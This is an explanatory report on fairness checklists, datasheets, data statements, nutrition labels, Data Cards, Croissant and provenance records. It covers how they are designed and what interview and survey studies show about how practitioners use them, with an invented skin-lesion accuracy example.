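# Fairness checklists, datasheets and dataset provenance: what they are meant to do and how practitioners use them

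## What checklists, datasheets and provenance records are for

Fairness checklists, datasheets and provenance records are documents meant to help teams build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do not treat some groups of people worse than others. A fairness checklist contains steps and questions that prompt a team to look for and reduce this unfairness at each stage of a project. A datasheet contains answers to set questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A provenance record shows where the data came from, who made it, what licence and consent cover it, and how it has changed.

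Checklists, datasheets and provenance records are intended for practitioners, the people who build, evaluate, manage or deploy AI systems as a job, including product managers as well as engineers. A dataset creator makes a dataset, and a dataset consumer later chooses and uses it. The two may never meet, and the consumer often has a use case (a particular task, set of users and setting) that the creator never thought about.

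### How a dataset leads to harm

Most AI systems today learn from examples. Engineers gather a dataset and train a model on part of it, adjusting the model until its outputs fit the examples. They then test the model on another part. Gaps and distortions in the examples tend to reappear in the model, and a fix for one kind of problem can be useless for another.

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector, notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces, and collects more pictures of women, which reduces the errors. Her colleague has a dataset of job candidates rated by human assessors, and his model predicts that women are less suitable. He also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes, because the ratings recorded the assessors' opinions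 of the candidates rather than the candidates' actual qualifications. To tell which problem they had, the engineers needed to know how the labels were produced, not just how many women were in each dataset.

Real datasets have both faults. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it recognises bridegrooms less reliably in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. Police data usually record arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of minority communities makes crime there look more common than it is. Test data can also hide a model's errors. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so commercial products that did badly on their faces scored almost as well as if they hadn't.

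Suresh and Guttag also describe harm that no account of a dataset would reveal. For example, a court may use a score designed to predict reoffending to decide the length of a sentence. A datasheet does little to address this problem, but a checklist can at least cover it, since it may include the decision to build the system and the way people use it after launch.

### Five types of harm

A fairness-related harm is one that falls more heavily on some groups of people than on others. Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist* lists five types, and a single system can cause several of them.

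An allocation harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities, resources or information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Amazon cancelled an automated hiring system because it amplified the gender biases of the technology industry. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others. According to the news site DIGIT, the UK's National Physical Laboratory found in tests that the face-search software police use on the national database produced, in some circumstances, false matches for 5.5% of Black subjects and 4.0% of Asian subjects, against 0.04% of white subjects. Gaps in accuracy can also lead to harms beyond poor service. A UK Parliament committee letter relays allegations that misidentification by police face recognition led to wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities.

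The other three types concern how a system portrays people. Stereotyping is the most common example in the literature. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women appear younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. Walsh reports in a summary for the University of California that when ChatGPT wrote nearly 40,000 résumés, it made the women 1.6 years younger and less experienced, and that it rated older male applicants as better qualified. If an employer relied on those ratings, the stereotype would become an allocation harm.

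Denigration means that a system is derogatory or offensive. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this "demeaning" and gives the example of Google Photos labelling a picture of Black people as gorillas. Over- or under-representation includes treating a group as if it did not exist, as when an image-tagging system has labels for Christian objects but none for a menorah. Katzman and colleagues stress that harms of portrayal affect the standing of a whole group, not just the person in the picture. This makes them harder to count than refused loans, so it is harder to show that a document reduced them.

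### The gap the tools were meant to fill

In 2020, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues) cited a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which had largely converged on a few ideas such as fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. Two teams can both endorse fairness but interpret it differently and build conflicting systems, and the principle doesn't specify what either team should do in practice. Gebru and colleagues observed that there was also no standard way to document a dataset, although a World Economic Forum paper had urged organisations in 2018 to record the provenance, creation and use of their data to avoid discrimination.

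Fairness checklists were a response to the vagueness of principles. They were modelled on checklists in aviation and surgery, which mostly help people remember steps they already know. That model suits fairness badly because there is no agreed set of steps to remember. Madaio and colleagues therefore prefer a comparison with structural engineering, where checklists make sure that the right people have met and discussed risks, including some not known in advance. They also took a warning from aviation and surgery, where pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, with fatal results in the 1980s, and surgeons at first refused to use their lists. Most early AI ethics checklists were sets of yes-or-no questions, and few of their designers seem to have involved practitioners. Madaio and colleagues wrote theirs with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They state in its introduction that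 working through the items "will not guarantee fairness"; the purpose is to prompt discussion.

The datasheet takes its name from electronics. Every capacitor or resistor comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because a seemingly trivial quirk in one component can cause serious trouble in a whole circuit. Gebru and colleagues, who circulated their first draft in March 2018, proposed the same for datasets. Answering the questions would make creators reflect on how the dataset came about and whom it might hurt, ideally while they could still make changes. The answers would help consumers decide whether the dataset suits their use case. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the sheet automatically, even though that would save time, because creators would then skip the reflection. They also said that a datasheet does not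 prove what a dataset contains. The analogy with electronics is limited, because electronics manufacturers work to international standards for conditions and tests, and dataset creators had nothing comparable.

Provenance records document who has held a dataset, when, and what they did to it, much like the chain of custody for evidence in a criminal case. They are needed because many datasets are built from older ones. One group scrapes web pages, another filters and labels the result, and a third merges it with two older collections. Along the way, the terms under which people first shared their words or pictures can be lost. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) describes how a team may train a model on restricted data and discover only afterwards that policy forbids using it. Database researchers had studied provenance for years, but Gebru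 and colleagues wrote that people in machine learning rarely discussed it. They did not intend datasheets to track provenance either, though datasheets include questions about licences and consent. Provenance records are less closely linked to fairness than the other tools are, because a dataset with spotless licences can still leave out most of the world. They can still show which older datasets a new one was built from, and so whose gaps it may have inherited, and whether the people in it agreed to be there.

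Fairness toolkits and model cards are easy to confuse with these documents. A fairness toolkit is software that computes fairness measures or adjusts a model. For example, it might check whether a lending model approves creditworthy applicants at the same rate in every group. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) studies such software, so its findings do not necessarily apply to the written questions in checklists and datasheets. Toolkits need something to measure, and practitioners working on chatbots and search engines have told researchers that they could not express fairness in their products as a difference in performance between groups. A model card describes a trained model, including its test results and intended use, whereas a datasheet describes the data used to train it. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) makes the same distinction.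 A dataset card, which accompanies a dataset on sharing platforms such as Hugging Face, is similar to a datasheet but shorter.

### Five steps from document to effect

A published template for a checklist, datasheet or provenance record protects people only if a team uses it and fills it in well. For a checklist, that means working through the items in earnest. People then have to read the result and act on it, and their actions have to reduce harm. A tool can succeed at one step and fail at the next, and different kinds of study test different steps.

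| Step | What failure looks like | Studies that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| A team uses the tool | The company endorses the template and nobody opens it | Interviews and surveys; counts of datasets that come with a document |
| The team fills it in well | Blank sections, text copied from another project, a wrong licence | Analyses of published documents and legal disclosures; audits that trace the data back to its source |
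| Someone reads it | A thorough datasheet sits in a folder | Interviews; observation of people choosing data at work |
| Someone acts on it | The reader sees that a group is missing and uses the dataset anyway | Experiments in which only some participants get the document; studies that follow real decisions |
| Less harm follows | The team changes the dataset and the product still fails the same people | Comparisons of outcomes for affected people, with and without the tool |

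The order is not perfectly strict. If Gebru and colleagues are right that filling in a datasheet prompts reflection, a creator who does so honestly may notice a problem and fix it before any consumer reads the datasheet. A study of readers would miss this effect.

Most research has focused on the early steps of the chain. Winecoff and Bogen catalogued 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI, excluding fairness checklists, and classified how each was tested. For 26 of them the only test was a feasibility analysis, in which the framework's developers or another group fill in the form for a real or hypothetical example. Gebru and colleagues' paper is in that group, although it also drew on feedback from product teams. A feasibility analysis shows only that the form can be completed, which falls short of what the table's first row describes. Among the studies with evidence from practice, Winecoff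 and Bogen list eleven that observed practitioners in a research setting, seven that studied them in their own workplaces and four that examined published documents, with one study in both of the last two groups. They found little evidence that directly ties documentation to better governance.

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reached a similar view of a broader class of tools. It reviewed 37 publications about 27 tools, including software toolkits and workshop guides as well as documents, and found no evidence of use for seven of the tools. Most evaluations examined whether people found the tool easy to use. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, defined as whether using the tool causes the intended change in a given setting. Ease of use is worth knowing about, but it can be misleading, because a document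 meant to interrupt a team's habits may need to be somewhat inconvenient.

They also separate the question of whether a tool can work under good conditions from the question of whether it makes a difference when people use it in their jobs. A laboratory experiment is well suited to the first question. If researchers randomly assign some participants to receive a datasheet, and those participants make different choices from the rest, the datasheet is very probably the reason. But participants usually work alone, for an hour or so, on a task that someone else chose. A practitioner who finds it simple to document a dataset in that setting may be unable to get a manager's agreement to spend time on it at work. Interviews can reveal obstacles like this, as well as deadlines and missing incentives, but they cannot establish what the team would have built without the tool.

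Whether these tools reduce harm is the hardest question to study. A convincing test would compare similar teams with and without a tool, inside companies that seldom admit researchers, and follow their products until the products had affected people. If random assignment were impossible, a company could introduce a checklist in some departments before others and compare the changes over time. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an improvement. Katzman and colleagues point out that reducing one harm can increase another. For example, if a team deletes every label connected with a religious group so that the system cannot apply them in insulting ways, the group disappears from the system's output.

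## How a fairness checklist and a datasheet work

The fairness checklist that Madaio and colleagues wrote at Microsoft includes creating a datasheet among its suggested tasks.

### The Microsoft checklist, phase by phase

The Microsoft checklist has six phases: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. Each begins with examples of meetings where the team could go through the items, such as design reviews or "go / no-go" discussions. Madaio and colleagues took this idea of "pause points" from medicine. Many earlier checklists grouped their items by ethical principle, so teams had to work out when in a project to consider a principle such as transparency. Practitioners in the co-design study wanted the items tied to points where work already stops.

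In the envision phase, before there is anything to test, the team describes what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it will affect. It considers whether the system should exist and, if so, whether it needs AI. It thinks about groups including people of different races, genders, ages, disability statuses and skin tones, and combinations of these. The team then looks for each of the five types of harm, and considers who would gain or lose power because of the system and which benefits the team would give up to prevent a harm. It also discusses the plan with subject experts, colleagues and members of the affected groups, who may not want the system built at all. If a use looks sensitive, premature or open to abuse, the team refers it to the company's leadership.

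In the define phase, the team specifies the system's architecture, datasets and fairness criteria. The architecture should include a way to shut the system down if it causes unexpected harm. For the datasets, the team decides how many examples it wants from each group, where they will come from, how to obtain meaningful consent, and whether the people collecting them might introduce their own biases. One suggestion is to oversample small groups, which means collecting more examples from them than their share of the population, while taking care not to overburden them.

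A fairness criterion is the team's own standard for the system. For example, a team might decide that no group's error rate may exceed the average by more than a set amount. The team chooses how to measure this, who judges the results and how much deviation to accept. The checklist sets no thresholds. Some practitioners had worried that fixed ones would be easy to game, and Madaio and colleagues left the choice to each team. But a team can also game its own threshold by picking one its system already meets.

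The team first sees results in the prototype phase. It builds trial versions of the datasets and the system, and returns to the define items if either differs from the plan. It documents both and tests the system against the fairness criteria. It then runs trials with varied users and breaks the results down by group, even if the system has met every criterion, because the criteria cover only the harms that someone predicted.

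The build phase repeats nearly all of this for the production version. The repetition is useful because production data often differs from what the team used in a prototype, but teams may skip checks that seem redundant, as airline pilots have done.

At launch, the team takes part in public benchmarks so that outsiders can compare its system with others. It sets up ways to handle complaints and outside audits, and agrees in advance on how it would decide whether to withdraw the system. In the evolve phase, which has no end date, it watches for unexpected users, keeps testing the fairness criteria, and periodically revises the system as social norms change.

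Sixteen of the items follow almost the same formula. The team reaches each one after scrutinising a plan, testing a version or listening to other people's concerns. If it has found a harm, it revises the system to reduce that harm. If it can't, it documents why, in most cases with plans for dealing with the consequences, and considers stopping. Stopping means abandoning development in the first four phases, calling off the deployment at launch, and rolling the system back or shutting it down after launch.

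The Microsoft formula improves on a yes-or-no list. Madaio and colleagues quote an item from an older checklist about whether a company has a process for assessing its product's risks. A team can answer yes without having discussed a single risk. Under the Microsoft formula, a team that finds a harm and carries on at least has to write down its reasons. However, the formula doesn't specify who must read those reasons or who has the authority to stop the project. Teams also only have to "consider" stopping, so a team that thinks about it for a minute and then writes that the deadline is fixed has arguably done what the item requires.

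### Deon, a checklist kept with the code

*An ethics checklist for data scientists*, by the data science company DrivenData, describes a tool called Deon. A programmer types one command, and Deon writes an ethics checklist to a file called ETHICS.md, which can be kept in the project's repository, the shared folder where a team keeps its code. DrivenData recommends doing this as the first step of a project. For a quick analysis, the programmer can add the checklist to the end of the working notebook instead.

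The default list has 21 items in five sections: data collection, data storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. Each item is a single question. Under data collection, for instance, the team asks whether it has made it possible to test for biased outcomes later, perhaps by recording race or gender. Under modelling, it asks whether it has tested the results for different groups, for example by comparing error rates, and under deployment, whether it can turn the model off.

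Deon covers some topics that the Microsoft checklist doesn't, such as data security, deletion requests and honest charts, but it goes less deeply into fairness. No item is about whether the system should exist, and the list doesn't specify what happens if the answer to a question is no. Most items begin with "Have we" or "Is there", the yes-or-no form that Madaio and colleagues criticise. DrivenData replies, in effect, that a general list can't recommend specific actions, and that the items are meant to start discussions among "good-faith actors". That seems fair, but it means the list depends on good faith, since a hurried team can tick all 21 boxes in a few minutes.

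The two checklists also differ in how they treat harms that haven't happened yet. Anyone can propose a new default item for Deon, but the proposal must include a published case in which neglecting the principle led to concrete harm. This rule keeps the list short and makes each item hard to dismiss, but it also excludes new kinds of harm until they have hurt someone and a case has been published. Teams can add such harms by writing their own version of the list, which DrivenData encourages. The Microsoft checklist, by contrast, starts with a phase for imagining harms.

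Keeping the file with the code lets engineers see it where they work and look up who changed it and when. Lawyers, product managers and people affected by the system are much less likely to open a code repository. DrivenData says data scientists shouldn't decide alone what is ethical, so someone still has to raise the questions in a meeting.

### The datasheet's seven groups of questions

Gebru and colleagues wrote about 50 questions for datasheets and arranged them in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset.

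| Group | What the creators write down | What a consumer could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, who they are and who paid | Notice that the original purpose differs from the new use case |
| Composition | What each record represents, how many there are, known errors, and the share of each subpopulation they have identified | Check whether the people a product will serve are in the data |
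| Collection process | How and when they got the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in it knew, agreed and could withdraw | Judge whether the data is out of date, or lacks consent |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data | Avoid using text that has lost its word order for a task that depends on word order |
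| Uses | Past and possible uses, anything that might lead to unfair treatment, and tasks to avoid | See a warning before training a model |
| Distribution | Who can have the data, and under what licence, fees and legal restrictions | Find out whether a commercial product may include it |
| Maintenance | Who looks after the dataset, how they announce changes, and how long they may keep personal data | Report an error or replace an old version |

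The dataset's creators answer the questions, sometimes with help from experts in other fields, such as anthropologists, who have long experience of collecting demographic information. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read every question before they collect any data, and then to answer each group of questions at the stage it covers. Reading the questions early matters because a creator who learns about the consent questions after downloading a million photographs will probably never be able to ask the people in them for consent.

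Gebru and colleagues reworded the datasheet questions after trying them on product teams at two large US technology companies. Many questions still begin with "Is there" or "Does the dataset", but are followed by a request for a description, so that answering only "yes" looks incomplete. Teams tended to avoid an early version's separate section on legal and ethical considerations, so Gebru and colleagues moved its questions into the stages where the issues arise. On the advice of lawyers, they also dropped questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations. Creators now report facts, such as whether they notified people and in what words, and readers can draw their own legal conclusions.

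Gebru and colleagues demonstrated the format by filling in datasheets for two well-known datasets, long after other researchers had made them. They chose these two partly because the existing documentation was so good. One was Labeled Faces in the Wild, which was made for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Someone who wants to estimate people's ages from their faces would learn from the datasheet's first answer that the dataset had a different purpose.

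The reflection that Gebru and colleagues didn't want automation to replace can change the dataset itself. Suppose a creator is halfway through a project when the question about subpopulations makes her realise that nobody has recorded the participants' ages. She can still ask them. A program that summarises the finished dataset would report that the age column is missing, but by then it may be too late to ask. Even a creator who answers every question carefully will leave gaps, though, because creators often have no demographic information, either because privacy rules prevent them from collecting it or because they took the data from the web.

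### Data statements, nutrition labels, Data Cards and Croissant

Other groups have kept much of the datasheet's content but changed its intended readers, length or form. Their designs also show where the case against automation is strong or weak.

A data statement describes a collection of text or speech, including which varieties of a language it contains, who the speakers were and who labelled the data. Listing the language only as "English" would be too vague, since a system trained on one community's English may misunderstand another's. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, expanded the design to 15 elements, including a short summary and a glossary, so that engineers, buyers of language technology and members of the communities it affects can all read it. They want people to keep writing data statements by hand, because automation "tends to produce distance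 between author and dataset". At a workshop in 2020, they had participants interview one another about their datasets and found that an outsider's questions drew out a useful level of detail.

Dataset nutrition labels are shorter and are modelled on food packaging. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) proposed an overview of a dataset's "ingredients" and presented a prototype with seven modules. Practitioners then told the designers that one fixed label couldn't suit everybody, because people usually look for data with a particular use in mind. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting second version, an interactive web page where the reader selects a use case and sees the alerts that apply to it. Colours show whether each problem has a known remedy. Another part of the page contains many of the datasheet's questions. McMillan-Major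 and colleagues class the label as suitable for non-experts too, but the second version is aimed at data scientists. Its weak point, which Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can carry alerts only for use cases somebody has already thought of.

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents a format designed at Google for readers with different levels of expertise, including reviewers who will never use the data but have a say in whether others may. A Data Card is a grid of short blocks covering up to 31 themes, and each row becomes more detailed from left to right. In the row on sensitive personal attributes, for example, the person filling in the card first ticks the attributes that the dataset contains, then notes whether the team collected each one deliberately or whether someone could merely infer it, and finally explains why the attributes are there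 and how they might affect the use of the data.

This layout separates the answers that software can fill in from those it can't. Pushkarna and colleagues found that tick-box answers were the easiest to give and the least useful. Software can often produce the middle level of detail, such as counts and statistical summaries, more accurately than people can. The explanations were the hardest part to write because they depended on knowledge that people had never put into words, but readers needed them to assess risks.

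In one of Pushkarna and colleagues' case studies, a Google team had labelled people in 30,000 images by perceived gender and age range, and reported on its Data Card that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". A program could have calculated that figure, but it took reviewers to question whether it was acceptable, which led to a discussion of when a labeller should choose "unknown". People who fill in a card by hand don't always think about their answers either. Pushkarna and colleagues saw some copy a finished card from a similar dataset and leave in answers that were wrong for the new one.

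Croissant goes furthest towards automation. It is a standard format for describing a dataset in a file that software can read, so that search engines can find the dataset and programs can load it. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added 20 fields based on datasheets and similar documents. For example, rai:dataBiases records known biases, and rai:annotatorDemographics records the backgrounds of the people who labelled the data. For DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the demographics field lists 104 raters, 57 women and 47 men, along with their ethnicities and generations.

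Most of these answers are machine-readable only in a limited sense. Of the 20 fields, 19 hold text and one holds the dates of collection. A program can easily find datasets with an empty bias field, but someone still has to judge what the others contain. For example, in Jain and colleagues' sample entry for ROOTS, a large multilingual collection of text, the bias field describes safety ratings of conversations. That description appears to belong to DICES-350, but checking the format wouldn't reveal the mistake because the field accepts any text.

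The practical case for automation has grown stronger as datasets have multiplied. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that people created more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025. Hugging Face and other large platforms support Croissant, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made the responsible-AI fields compulsory for datasets submitted in 2026. Arda and colleagues tested how well AI models could fill in Croissant's fields by reading the papers that describe datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 0.71 out of 1, and newer models may well do better. But even a perfect score would only mean that the model had found everything the creators wrote. If the creators never considered who was missing from their data, the correct entry is a blank. Gebru and colleagues would have little reason to oppose software that saves creators from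 typing the same answer twice, but it can't do the thinking they wanted the questions to prompt.

### An invented example: 10,000 pictures of skin

The following example is invented. A team has 10,000 images of skin lesions, of which 9,600 come from lighter-skinned patients and 400 from dark-skinned patients. It trains a model to tell cancers from harmless lesions and tests it on new images with the same mix. The model is right about 92% of the lesions on lighter skin and 70% of those on dark skin. Its overall accuracy is the average of the two figures, weighted by the size of each group:

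0.96 × 92% + 0.04 × 70% = 91.12%

The model is wrong about 30% of the lesions on dark skin and 8% of those on lighter skin. Yet its overall accuracy is less than one percentage point below the 92% it reaches on lighter skin. It would still be about 88% accurate overall if it were wrong about every lesion on dark skin. The team has little incentive to fix the problem if it cares only about overall accuracy, because closing the gap completely would add 0.88 percentage points. The team could gain as much by raising accuracy on lighter skin from 92% to just under 93%.

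A team using the Microsoft checklist would have several chances to notice the problem. In the envision phase, the team considers a list of characteristics that includes skin tone. In the define phase, it decides how many images it needs from each group, and someone might object that 400 is too few. In the prototype phase, it breaks down its user-testing results by group, so it would see accuracies of 92% and 70% instead of the overall 91%. Deon's item on fairness across groups would reveal the same gap.

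The relevant datasheet question, in the composition group, is about subpopulations and their shares. From the answer, a consumer would learn that only 4% of the images show dark skin. The answer wouldn't include the 70%, which describes one model rather than the data. But in the uses group, the creators could warn that a model trained on these images might work less well on dark skin, and a careful consumer would then test for that.

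All of this assumes that somebody recorded the patients' skin tone. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh (2021) went through eleven public skin-image datasets listed by a research workshop. Only one had labels for skin type, and those covered 579 of its 1,373 patients. For the other ten, an accurate answer to the subpopulations question would have been that the dataset doesn't identify any by skin tone. Deon's item about making later bias tests possible is useful here if the team reads it before collecting the images.

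SLICE-3D, a real dataset, has the same problem on a larger scale. It contains more than 400,000 images of skin lesions from seven dermatology centres, with no record of skin tone. A 2024 skin cancer detection competition based on it drew more than 79,000 submissions. In *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label*, Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025) made a label for the dataset by answering about 60 questions and having two dermatologists review the result. The label lists the missing skin-tone data as a limitation and warns against using models trained on the images for people with darker skin. The warning is clear and useful even though nobody could calculate what share of the images show dark skin. Li and colleagues add that little research has examined how such labels affect which datasets people choose.

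Even with good records, breaking down the results may not reveal much. If the invented team tests its model on 2,000 images, only 80 will show dark skin, so the margin of error around the 70% is about 10 points in either direction. Accuracy also gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. If 5% of the lesions are cancers, the 80 images will include about four, far too few to estimate how often the model misses cancer in dark-skinned patients.

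More images of dark skin would help, but neither document provides them. Copying the 400 existing images would give them more weight in training without adding any new patients. To make dark-skinned patients 20% of the dataset while keeping all the current images, the team would need 2,000 more images of dark skin, five times as many as it has. It would have to find clinics, obtain consent and pay for the work without overburdening a small group, which the checklist warns against.

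The team also has to decide how large a gap it can accept, and neither the checklist nor the datasheet sets a limit. A difference of three points might be tolerable where the alternative is no specialist at all, but unacceptable where patients could see a dermatologist the same week. It also matters whether the extra errors are missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies.

Neither document can make anyone act. The team could state in the datasheet that few of its images show dark skin. It could then record, as the checklist's formula requires, that it had no budget to collect more, consider stopping, and launch anyway. The team would have completed the paperwork honestly, and the model would still get 30% of the lesions on dark skin wrong.

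## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

To find out whether teams use checklists and datasheets, most researchers have simply asked them. The two most detailed studies are early ones, from 2020 and 2022, and they describe companies where hardly anyone had a routine for dealing with fairness. Some of what they describe is now out of date, but researchers have kept finding the same obstacles since.

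### What practitioners wanted from a checklist in 2020

While designing the Microsoft checklist, Madaio and colleagues also studied how their 48 participants already dealt with fairness. These practitioners worked on 37 products, services and consulting projects in fields such as advertising, healthcare and finance. Fifteen were product or program managers, and 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, and asked people to pass the invitation on.

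The study began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. Interviewees saw a surgical checklist as an example but no fairness checklist, so their first answers weren't reactions to a particular draft. The next stage was 27 workshops with 38 people. Participants stuck notes on items they wanted to change and put coloured dots on those that would be especially easy or hard for their teams. In the later workshops, they also discussed storyboards of a checklist succeeding or failing inside a company.

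Few participants had any formal process for fairness. One said that engineers would occasionally spot something that looked unfair, discuss it and find a fix. Others said that issues came up because two colleagues sat near each other or met in a hallway. Fairness work mostly depended on individual advocates who cared about it.

Advocates for fairness faced social and career risks when they raised concerns. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no set point for raising objections. Another had heard senior employees tell a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, although junior employees risk more by objecting. Pressure to release products quickly made objections even less welcome. One participant, whose competitors worked to a weekly schedule, said that the company would die if it spent three years on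 a product.

Most participants liked the idea of a checklist, mainly because it could make fairness part of the official process. One said their team always had more priorities than time and dropped work outside that process first, however much everyone cared about it. If the process required the team to stop and look for harms, no advocate would have to volunteer to hold up the launch. Some had seen accessibility, the work of making products usable for disabled people, become official in this way. One participant said that teams had once refused to delay a release over accessibility problems, but now they "definitely block shipping".

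Participants also wanted help with the content, because many were afraid of missing something and didn't know what to ask. They suggested templates and worked examples. One remembered privacy forms that came with a row or two already filled in, which made it much easier to think of the rest.

Above all, the practitioners wanted managers to treat fairness as part of the job. Many companies judge product managers by key performance indicators (KPIs), a small set of measures that leadership watches, and fairness work didn't improve any of them. One participant imagined sending a vice-president a quarterly list of product managers, coloured green, yellow or red by how they were doing on fairness.

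That proposal is in tension with what participants feared most. Several worried that a checklist would suggest a team could guarantee fairness by completing a form. One recalled colleagues who had wrongly believed this about security checklists. Another pointed out that product managers already gain from looking as if they have done the right thing. A manager with a red mark has a strong reason to tick boxes, so an incentive to use the checklist may also encourage people to fill it in badly. Madaio and colleagues report both the wish for KPIs and the fear of gaming, but they don't have a way to introduce KPIs without encouraging gaming.

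The checklist items on consulting the groups a system affects and on monitoring fairness after launch looked especially hard to carry out. Most participants thought consultation would be difficult, partly because they lacked money and partly because their usual research methods didn't cover it. After launch, teams typically tracked things like speed, revenue and the number of users, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it earlier. The researchers kept both kinds of item anyway, to give teams a reason to push for change.

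Nobody in the study used the checklist on a real project. Participants said what they expected to help, and Madaio and colleagues planned pilot studies to test those expectations. Until the checklist is tested, the expectations are weak evidence of whether it works. Participants' accounts of how their teams already handled fairness are much better evidence, because they describe direct experience, and that part of the study has held up well.

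### What happened when 14 practitioners filled in a datasheet

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) describes how practitioners used a datasheet form. In the summer of 2020, the researchers recruited 15 people from four teams at one large international technology company, and 14 completed the study. After interviewing participants about how they documented data, the researchers gave them a 15-page Word file with 51 datasheet questions and a well-made example. They asked participants to answer the questions for a dataset they had worked with recently, then interviewed them again.

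The first interviews showed that documentation was ad hoc. Information about a dataset might be in a wiki, a slide deck, an email or a team newsletter. Several participants thought the best description of a dataset was the code that produced it, because a separate document could go out of date. This is a reasonable view, but code usually doesn't explain why somebody collected the data or whether the people in it agreed. One team began keeping a short text file recording where its data came from after someone developed a model on data of unknown origin. A participant said that data was "very useful" but couldn't be used without documentation.

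Heger and colleagues also call these habits myopic. Participants wrote down what they needed themselves, above all whether the company's privacy policies allowed them to use a dataset. They paid much less attention to whether they should use it and what might go wrong if they did.

Of the 11 completed datasheets that the researchers analysed, only one had detailed answers throughout. The participant who wrote it spent five or six hours on the exercise, one or two of them on the answers and the rest on noting where the company already kept the information. Other participants took between half an hour and three hours. Most answered the first part of a question but skipped the request for details that followed. For example, when asked whether older versions of the dataset would remain available and, if so, how, several people just wrote "Yes".

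When participants didn't know an answer, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one asked somebody else to confirm an answer. This was partly a matter of effort, but also because the company divided the work, and most participants knew only their own part of a dataset's history. Data scientists who received a finished dataset often couldn't say how others had collected it, and trusted that the previous team had done things properly. Engineers closer to the collection struggled with the questions about cleaning and labelling.

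The questions also didn't suit some data. The researchers had asked for datasets that rarely change, but 10 of the 14 participants chose data streams that kept growing. When asked over what period the data had been collected, one participant replied that collection had started when the company was founded and was still going on.

The researchers worried most that participants didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns. When asked about the benefits of a datasheet, participants talked about finding data, helping new colleagues and keeping knowledge when people leave. They mentioned responsible AI only after the interviewer prompted them, in some cases more than once. Even a participant trained as the team's contact for responsible AI needed a prompt.

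One datasheet question asks whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. Five participants answered no in some form, and others mentioned only uses that policies or regulations ruled out. Some objected to being asked about future harm. One said that they could not predict the future, and another that people can abuse any data. That's true, but the datasheet also asks whether anything about the dataset's contents or collection could lead to unfair treatment. A creator can often answer that without predicting anything, for example by saying that one group is nearly absent from the data.

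A few participants said that the exercise had made them think, including about datasets other than the one they were documenting. This gives some support to Gebru and colleagues' hope that answering the questions would prompt reflection. But thinking harder about a dataset doesn't necessarily lead people to think about whom it might hurt. Heger and colleagues recommend spelling out the link, for instance by following a question about demographic groups with advice on testing a model for gaps between them. Participants mostly asked for automation, which the researchers support only for simple tasks such as extracting basic facts about a dataset.

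Heger and colleagues rightly insist that their study isn't an evaluation of datasheets. Gebru and colleagues wanted teams to adapt the questions and answer them as a project went along. Participants in the study by Heger and colleagues got the full list at once, for data that already existed, as an extra task for somebody else's research, so they had little reason to take care. But they also had a good example to follow and researchers waiting for the result, which is more support than many practitioners get. It is hard to say whether ordinary working conditions would produce better or worse datasheets.

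The researchers had no obvious motive to make datasheets look bad, since two of them, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped write both the original datasheet proposal and the Microsoft checklist study.

### Why documentation loses out

Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI. The participants came from AI platform companies, large technology corporations and consulting firms, and ten were based outside the United States, so the findings are less likely to reflect one company's habits. All of them already worked on documenting data, models or systems and were probably among the practitioners most sympathetic to documentation, but they still described many obstacles.

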